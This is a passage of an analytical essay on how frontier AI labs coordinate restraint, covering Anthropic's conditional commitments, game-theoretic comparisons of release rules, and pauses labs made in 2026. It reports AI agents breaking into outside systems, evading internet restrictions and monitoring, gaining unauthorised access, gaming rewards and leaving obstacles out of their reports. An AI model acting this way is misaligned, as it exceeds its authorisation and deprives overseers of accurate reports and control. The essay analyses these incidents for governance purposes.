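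This was close to "comply in action, defy in thought", but Leahy's reasoning was nearer to norm (1). He was supporting a custom that OpenAI was trying to start, though it hardly existed yet, and he did not describe predicting a majority vote. The result of such a vote would have depended heavily on who took part. A vote between only OpenAI and Leahy, before he changed his mind, would have been a tie. Many other researchers had criticised OpenAI for withholding the model, so a wider vote among people able to copy it might well have favoured publication.

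His restraint did not keep the capability private for long. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Leahy's tests had shown that his version was weaker than OpenAI's, so publishing it would probably have done little good or harm. He still believed in open research, and the following year he co-founded EleutherAI, which went on to train large language models and publish them for anyone to use.

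## Holding back only if competitors do

Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself, but two other people published theirs that August. Many people at frontier labs similarly expect that if one company stops training or releasing models while its competitors carry on, comparable models will come out anyway. They conclude that a lab should commit to restraint that would put it at a disadvantage only if its rivals do so too. This is called a conditional commitment, and Anthropic has organised much of its safety policy around such commitments since February 2026.

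### Why one careful lab may not be enough

The fullest official statement of the case is in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, which no single developer controls. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

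Suppose five labs agree that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if any of them keeps scaling without strong safeguards, and a 2% chance if all of them stop to build such safeguards. If four labs carry on, the fifth cannot lower the risk by stopping. It may even raise the risk to, say, 11%, because everyone loses the benefit of its safety research. A lab that cared only about the world would then carry on too, although it would stop if the other four did.

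This reasoning applies much better to some dangers than others. A person who wants help making a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so one lab's strong protections may achieve little if a similar model is available elsewhere. But one lab can reduce the risk of accidents even if nobody follows. If five labs each did a training run with an independent 2% chance of disaster, the total risk would be 9.6%, and one lab could cut it to 7.8% by stopping. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, other companies' safeguards made no difference. A lab therefore has a better excuse for releasing a model whose equivalent is already on sale than for taking risks inside its own data centres.

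Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, has personally given further reasons. He expects a long period in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a lab that paused alone during such a period would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also compares the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw.

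Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but they depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence persuasive. He doubts that anyone can specify them in advance, so he opposes promising a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a more hopeful argument for staying in the race. He thinks a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

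There is some evidence for this kind of influence besides Amodei's account of his recruits. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. These frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

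### Why this is not the unilateralist's curse

The five labs in the example above already agree about the danger. Each continues because, by its own standards, it does better to continue while the others do. The curse, by contrast, comes from labs' misjudgments. None of these five is mistaken, so pooling their test results would not help them.

Whether conditional commitments can solve this problem depends on what each lab would do if all the others stopped. In the example, the last lab would stop too, because that would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which every player is willing to cooperate if confident that the others will. Matching promises are enough to secure cooperation if everyone believes them.

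But a lab that also cares about money might carry on after the others had stopped, because it would then have the market to itself. If every lab reasoned like this, all five would race even though each would prefer that they all stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it unless someone can enforce them.

Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem, a term that covers both cases. Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the race mainly as a coordination problem. If he is right, conditional promises among the willing labs would leave out the companies that matter most, and only a law could bring them in. This is consistent with the policy, in which Anthropic says the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for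 third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

The conditional view also reverses pivotal reasoning. A lab considers the cases in which someone else will act, rather than those in which everyone else has held back, and asks how little its own model would add to the danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis.

In the simple model of the curse, a second release does neither good nor harm, so if somebody else releases, a lab has no reason either to release or to hold back. To have a reason to release, it must be able to do some good by staying near the frontier, for instance through its safety research or its influence on laws. The case for holding back only if competitors do therefore depends on how much good that is, and the lab has a financial interest in estimating it to be high.

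A lab can also be wrong about what its rivals will do. If each of five labs releases a model because it expects another to release one, all five may release something that none of them would have released first.

### How the clause on rivals grew

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards each level of AI capability would require. The company promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Its exception for competitors was very narrow. Williams and Freund quote a clause under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help stop it.

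A footnote in the second version, of October 2024, gave Anthropic much more room to lower its safeguards. A competitor no longer had to be about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

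Few readers seem to have given the footnote much weight, because the headline promise stayed the same. Anthropic still called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first description of such policies suggested that a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks, provided it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe.

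Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that could automate AI research itself. Anthropic's own plans include:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to check them for threats;
- systematic tests of its models' alignment;
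- an internal team better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its paid testing programme.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. They say a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including attackers backed by leading states and the company's own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic thinks this would probably require something like Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against state-level attackers. It says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone.

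Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The reversal matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because it then keeps the safeguards it started with, which are now the weaker ones.

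Karnofsky's explanation is that the old goals were out of reach. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights against states within the two years or so in which Anthropic might need to, except by pausing development, possibly for years. He also thought the old rules gave staff a strong incentive to find that no model had crossed a high threshold, because finding that one had could have forced Anthropic to stop. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the staff made unreasonable decisions.

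Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It called the necessary judgments "more subjective than we would like". This fits Karnofsky's account, although a critic could say that the company was changing a threshold it was about to cross. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, which counts against that reading but does not rule it out, given the timing.

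Anthropic has since made smaller changes. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whether or not the policy required it. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November, revised the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is no longer crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

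### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic's conditional promises are in an appendix to the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of the three apply only to what the company calls highly capable models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. For example, if the effective scale of models normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. For the doubling to count, the company must also find it plausible that automation is responsible for much of the increase in speed, and likely that progress will accelerate further.

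| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads: it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
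| Competitors are careful: all those that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every one of them can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for similar or lower cost | Strong evidence of the improvement | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

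Anthropic decides for itself whether any of these situations has arisen. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

When marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the published risk report. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

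The appendix leaves a large gap between the first two situations. If a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic's argument about competition describes this situation, which may also be the usual one. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Amodei's estimates in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The policy does not define "significant lead" or "close", so a gap of a few months could count as either.

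If Anthropic cannot find out how careful a rival is, it also lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to delay to match that rival. Karnofsky defends this requirement, arguing that a promise to pause without proof of what competitors were doing could force the company into a very costly step that nobody inside or outside it thought was a good idea. He describes the appendix as a statement of intentions, not a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

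These definitions became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card saying that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects.

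The appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the promises may now apply. But the company did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them, and it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

The same episode shows how hard it would be to judge a competitor, since even an evaluator with unusual access could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. In August, Anthropic said the available evidence suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

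A rival would have much less evidence. Anthropic removed some of its forecasts from the public version because they might help other developers move faster. If every lab adopted Appendix A and protected its secrets in the same way, none could gather the evidence that would oblige it to wait for the others. Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence if the labs let them vouch for a competitor's safeguards.

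OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses by 2025. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and that it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. This resembled Anthropic's second version, which started from strong safeguards and allowed them to be lowered in response to a competitor's behaviour. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was closer to what Anthropic adopted a year later. The company presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same.

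### Matching restraint and matching recklessness

Conditional commitments and the principle of conformity agree when every competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic then has to match those safeguards before it goes ahead with a highly capable model, even if it thinks the extra protection is unnecessary. A lab following a norm of restraint would do the same. Copying a competitor's better safeguard is also a modest form of deference, because the lab accepts that someone else has found a better way to reduce a risk.

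The principle of conformity and conditional commitments differ when one lab goes ahead. In the opening example, the principle gives the fifth lab a reason to hold back. Under conditional commitments, the fifth lab's release frees the other four from their promises, whether or not that lab judged correctly. The four may still hold back, and Anthropic explicitly reserves the right to do so, but no rule requires them to.

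Conditional restraint can therefore make the curse worse. On the assumptions used earlier, each of five labs has a 16% chance of taking a harmful step at V* = −1, so an average of 0.8 labs take it. If every lab follows as soon as one acts, the chance that someone acts is still 58%, but the average rises to 2.9 labs. The increase matters a great deal for training runs that each carry their own risk of an accident, but not if the first release does all the damage.

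A condition that every rival must meet can also easily go unmet. If each of four competitors were 80% likely to restrain itself, independently of the others, all four would do so only 41% of the time. In June, the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if all its competitors did too, saying it "never has to be kept" because at least one competitor would always refuse.

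A lab could instead promise to hold back if at least three of its four competitors did. On the same assumptions, that condition would be met 82% of the time. Such a promise would make accidents less likely, since each lab that holds back removes its own share of the risk. It would do less about misuse, because the remaining competitor could still offer criminals an unprotected model. For misuse, Anthropic therefore has a reason to require all four competitors to hold back, which makes its promise less likely to bind it.

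Two labs that each wait for strong evidence of the other's safeguards may both wait indefinitely. Anthropic carries out its own plans regardless and publishes evidence that it has done so, in the hope that others will respond. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished building its internal system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. It had compared the system with the work of outside testers on its biological weapons filters. A competitor could build a similar system without slowing down much, which is probably why Anthropic could make this promise alone.

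### What critics make of the 2026 change

Some of the anger about the new policy concerned broken promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people who relied on them. He says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

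Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, though they largely agree with its reasons for the change. The footnote is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of a promise. But a conditional commitment works only if competitors believe it, and they will be harder to convince now that Anthropic has loosened its best-known promise.

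Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the pause itself. They think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments and other companies to act. A published report that calls the risks unacceptable and then justifies carrying on would not have the same effect, in their view. Yet they had never thought that Anthropic was likely to pause. They compare three options:

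- keep the promise and fall behind;
- keep it and use the exception, which would reward the company for arguing that its models added little risk;
- drop it and openly explain why.

They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest than to leave commitments in the document that nobody will follow in practice. This is a good argument for changing the document, but it does not show that pausing would have been wrong, because a company can be honest about being unwilling to do something it ought to do.

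Anthropic's announcement in November partly tests Karnofsky's claim that companies make franker assessments when the consequences are lighter. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, a finding that might have forced it to stop under the old policy. But it also had another reason to be frank, since it was about to sell shares and could face legal trouble for misleading investors. And a warning is less useful if a company issues it only when it no longer has to act on it.

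Other labs might also copy the weaker commitments without copying the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced alongside them. Karnofsky hopes for the opposite, because he expects outsiders to compare companies' actual reports, so that a good one puts pressure on the rest. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. METR, an outside organisation, has since answered part of this objection by publicly challenging one of Anthropic's central estimates in its review of the August report.

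They also argue that a company that blames competition for its choices should push harder than others for regulation that would bind everyone. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly does this. But the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei responded by listing decisions that had hurt the company, including its support for California's SB 53, its strict filters on biology and the delay of Mythos. thezvi agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

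Calvin's list of complaints also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". The conditional view depends on this premise, since a lab that could do as much good from slightly behind would lose little by slowing down alone. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic's history supports this. When it published the first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the strongest model, and 11 companies followed Anthropic's example anyway. thezvi adds that a lab that leads in order to improve its rivals' safety also pushes them to build more powerful systems faster, which is not worthwhile if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

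A lab may therefore be able to hold back more on its own than the argument about competition suggests. Williams and Freund proposed that Anthropic promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither measure would depend on what its rivals do. In late November Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, though it did not promise to keep them there.

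That month, Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, whatever its competitors did. The 14 days are a rough measure of what the company thinks it can do alone. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei wants all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

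## One release and one training run under each form

Five labs have each trained a model that can find and exploit security flaws, and each could release it to the public next month. Suppose a broad release would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and the labs' errors have a standard deviation of 1. The labs estimate the value at −1.8, −1.3, −0.9, −0.5 and +0.4. If each acts on its own estimate, the fifth lab releases its model.

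If the labs pooled their evidence instead, their joint estimate would be −0.82, the average of the five, and nobody would release. If each lab raised its action threshold to 1.13, the fifth lab's estimate of +0.4 would be too low for it to release. A vote would go four to one against. If the labs picked one lab to decide for everyone, the release would go ahead only if they picked the fifth. With less lucky errors, any of these rules could let the harmful release through, so it is more useful to compare how often each one does.

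### How often each rule gets it right

| Rule | Form of the principle | Released when the true value is −1 | Released when it is +1 | Average gain per decision (best possible: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts alone | None | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| One designated lab decides | Norm of restraint | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| Each lab raises its threshold to about 1.13 | Epistemic deference | 8.0% | 94.9% | 0.43 |
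| Majority vote | Norm of restraint | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 |
| Labs pool their estimates | Collective deliberation | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

The last column assumes that good and harmful releases are equally common. The other figures come from the normal curve, and a reader can check them with a standard table:

- Acting alone, the labs all avoid a harmful release with probability 0.841 to the fifth power, which leaves 57.8%. They all miss a good one with probability 0.159 to the fifth power, about once in 10,000 cases.
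- A designated lab makes each mistake 15.9% of the time, like any lab on its own.
- With a threshold of 1.13, a lab needs an error above 2.13 to release a harmful model, which happens 1.7% of the time. At least one of five labs does so 8.0% of the time. When the release is good, a lab holds back if its error is below 0.13, which happens 55.2% of the time, and all five hold back 5.1% of the time.
- A vote goes wrong if at least three labs misjudge the release. Exactly three do so 2.8% of the time, four 0.3% and five 0.01%, which makes 3.1%.
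- The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. The pooled estimate has the wrong sign only if that average is off by more than 2.24 standard deviations, which happens 1.3% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also plotted these strategies for five actors over a range of true values. In their results, a majority vote came close to the payoff of someone who knew the true value. The two rules that need no communication, the designated decider and the raised threshold, did nearly as well on average as the rules that need it. The order in the table stays the same if the true values are ±0.3 or ±2.

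The ranking can change if good releases are much more common than harmful ones. If good releases outnumbered those that did an equal amount of harm by more than about 2.6 to 1, five labs acting alone would do better than one designated lab, because the designated lab misses so many good releases. The five labs would do better than a majority vote only if the ratio were above about 18 to 1. A decider who knew the ratio would lower its threshold, so these figures make acting alone look better than it should.

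The table illustrates how the rules rank under the model's assumptions, but its figures are not estimates for real labs. Nobody has measured the true value of a release or how far labs' estimates tend to stray from it, and the low figures for voting and pooling are based on the assumption that labs report honestly and obey the result.

Epistemic deference can also do better than 8%, the figure for labs that know nothing of one another's views. If the fifth lab learned the other four estimates, it could calculate the average of −0.82 itself and do as well as if the labs had pooled their evidence. This works only because the estimates in this model contain everything the labs know, which real estimates would not.

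### What each form asks of a lab before a release

Collective deliberation would have to begin before the launch, while the fifth lab could still change its plans. That lab would tell the other four that it had such a model and show them its test results, what its safeguards block, and its evidence of benefits, such as how many flaws the model has helped defenders fix. The others would share the same kinds of information about their own models. Anything that could serve as instructions for an attack would go to an outside tester instead.

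The labs would then work out why their estimates differ. The others might learn that the fifth lab's safeguards are better than theirs. Each lab would still judge for itself, but the threshold would be zero, because the pooled estimate already takes everyone's errors into account. Labs that pooled their evidence and then demanded an estimate of 1.13 would be correcting for the same errors twice, and would miss 61% of the good releases at +1.

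This would probably take several weeks, since the labs would need to run each other's tests. If the fifth lab still disagreed at the end, nobody could stop it. Because of competition law, the labs might have to pass their launch plans through a government tester.

Epistemic deference would take a few days and require no disclosure. The fifth lab would write down its own estimate, then correct it for any verdicts its rivals had published. If it found no published verdicts, it would use pivotal reasoning instead.

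No board could apply a threshold of 1.13 exactly, but it means that the estimated value of a release should be slightly larger than the lab's typical error. A lab could check how far off its earlier forecasts of misuse were, and whether the release would still look beneficial after an error of that size. The fifth lab's estimate of +0.4 is too small to pass this test. But the people making this judgment would be the same people who want the release, and outsiders could check it only if the lab published its estimate before and after the correction.

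Under a norm of restraint, the most demanding part of a vote is the agreement the labs must reach beforehand. They would have to agree on an exact question, such as whether any of them may offer this kind of capability to the general public before March, decide who votes and when, and promise to obey the result. They would share their evidence, as with any vote, and three noes would stop the release. The fifth lab could publish its dissent and ask for another vote when the evidence changed.

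If the labs deferred to a government instead, the lab would show its evidence to officials rather than rivals, and officials would set the standard and could stop the release. The voluntary US review gives officials up to 30 days. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but they began after Anthropic had released the model, so customers lost a product they were using.

### Limited access and published weights

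Real labs can choose something between releasing a model and holding it back, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a conference paper on game theory and security, argues that this is where the important decision lies. It treats the decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. A lab chooses when defenders and attackers each get access to a model that would help both. Defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, so a stronger model for everybody may leave them no better off. Giving defenders the model first gives them a protective lead, which the lab must weigh against the drawbacks of delaying its wider release. According to the paper, existing safety frameworks cover only whether to deploy a model, not when.

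OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company initially limited the model to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. A staged release changes the question for the five labs under every form. They would need to estimate the value of each stage separately, and a vote would be about who gets access first and for how long.

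Limited access also reduces the harm from mistakes, because the lab can withdraw the model. Suppose a lab always noticed a harmful release in time to prevent three-quarters of the damage, and a good release did as much good as before. The average gain from acting alone would then rise from 0.21 to 0.43, and the gain from a majority vote from 0.47 to 0.48. The vote would still be better, but the difference might be too small to justify weeks of delay. However, Bostrom and colleagues warn that undoing a step can lead to a wasteful tug-of-war between actors who disagree.

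If the lab publishes the model's weights, it gives up this safety margin. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed the release of a downloadable model. *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, from the news digest Particle.news, reports that the company wanted more time to review high-risk areas, since it could not retract the weights. Because a lab can publish later but cannot undo publication, the threshold should be higher for weights even before the lab corrects for the views of its peers. The three forms are therefore most useful for weights, where a delay of a few weeks for consultation is minor compared with an irreversible mistake.

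### The same labs decide on a training run

Now suppose the five labs are each considering a run that would produce a more capable model. They have to judge its value before the model exists. That makes their errors larger, because nobody can test the model's skills or its behaviour yet. If the typical error doubles to 2, while the true value is still −1 or +1, every rule does worse:

| Rule | Harmful run starts | Good run starts |
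|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts alone | 84% | 99.7% |
| One designated lab decides | 31% | 69% |
| Each lab raises its threshold to about 2.2 | 25% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 17% | 83% |
| Labs pool their estimates | 13% | 87% |

The threshold has to rise from 1.13 to about 2.2 because a favourable estimate is now weaker evidence. Pooling still does best, but even five labs sharing everything would start a harmful run about one time in eight. The table also understates the damage from acting alone, because each run carries its own risk of an accident and, on average, 1.5 of the five labs would start a harmful run.

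A lab can reduce this error by making the decision in stages, starting with smaller runs and stopping at checkpoints to test the partly trained model. Collective deliberation would then require the labs to consult not only before the run starts, but also at agreed checkpoints and before staff begin using the model for internal work. They would share the planned amount of computation, the abilities they expect, the safeguards around the run and the results at each checkpoint. They could keep the training technique secret, though a rival might guess something about it from an unexpected jump in ability.

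Internal use needs its own decision because a model can do harm without being released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after finding new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Anthropic said in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. If a lab's tests can miss such problems, the lab may overestimate a run's value even after the model exists.

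Epistemic deference is harder for training runs than for releases because runs can be secret. A public refusal to release a model gives rivals some evidence of danger, but a lab that isn't training a larger model may lack chips, money or ideas, so its inactivity is weak evidence. A lab considering a run therefore has to suppose that its rivals decided against one, without knowing how many of them are able to start one.

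Outsiders may not learn about problems during development either. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Until labs routinely report it, a lab that thinks it knows how its competitors' training has gone may lack the most important evidence.

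Under a norm of restraint, labs could agree on what would stop a run and what would let it resume. OpenAI has such a rule internally, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so people who want to continue have to show that it is safe. Five labs could apply the same idea to each other, keeping a run with an unexplained warning sign paused until a majority had accepted an explanation.

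A lab that pauses a harmful run may still resume it by mistake. Suppose it reviews the run every week, with a fresh error of standard deviation 1 each time, and resumes after the first favourable review. With five reviews, it has a 58% chance of resuming, the same as the chance that at least one of five labs acting alone would proceed, because one optimistic judgment is enough. Averaging the five reviews would cut the chance to 1.3%. The lab should therefore decide, before it begins reviewing, what evidence would justify a restart, and then judge all the reviews together.

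### What the labs did in 2026

Frontier labs have made several decisions to hold back, and their own explanations show what those decisions rested on.

| Decision | Reason the lab gave | Role of other labs' views |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of training in February and froze changes to its training environments in April | Signs that models were gaming their rewards, and faulty environments | None given |
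| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer | Its own models' unauthorised actions during tests | OpenAI's account of its break-in prompted Anthropic's investigation |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | None given |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | An agent had got around its internet restrictions | None given |
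| OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed the company's own tests | None given |

OpenAI says it paused over the summer because of the break-in and because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the level its safety policy calls Critical for cyberattacks. It says keeping such systems aligned is a challenge for the whole field, but it doesn't mention what any other lab thought about continuing. The pause was a burden for the company, which had to strengthen the isolation of its research systems one workload at a time. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

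OpenAI had voluntarily told the Trump administration about its plans to delay Astra, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the company judged the eventual release by its own safety policy rather than deferring to officials. Part of its case for release was a simulated test based on the task that had led to the break-in. According to OpenAI, an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

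The September pause followed the same pattern. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, later reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October, so OpenAI evidently did not require their confirmation before restarting.

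GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab cancelling a planned release. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed OpenAI's safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

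OpenAI chose the tests, decided that one model had failed and decided that its successor was good enough. According to the company's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor's alignment was similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cited a similar fault among its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. It may have had good reasons to accept the fault in the successor, and a vote or a consultation would have shown whether other labs found those reasons convincing.

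In February Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, so it went back to a version from three days earlier. A lab can undo this kind of mistake during training but not after publishing the model's weights. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both decisions to the company's own observations.

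In July, OpenAI's account of its break-in prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it paused some evaluations and training environments while it improved its monitoring and isolation. This resembles collective deliberation, since a rival's evidence changed what a lab believed about its own models. But OpenAI published the evidence to everyone after the event, and Anthropic did not say it had adopted OpenAI's judgment about whether to keep training.

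Even learning what a rival had decided was difficult that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was pausing while Anthropic said no pause was required. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its development and testing after the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A lab that had treated Anthropic's public position in mid-August as a peer's judgment against pausing would not have known that Anthropic had slowed some of its own work.

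None of these decisions is an example of the principle of conformity. In the five-lab example, four labs hold back because their own estimates are negative, and they would do so without the principle. Only the fifth lab can conform, by holding back from a release it would otherwise have made. OpenAI and Anthropic explain their pauses as the four cautious labs would. Private conversations may also have influenced them, since the companies were discussing safety coordination by September, but neither company's explanation mentions this.

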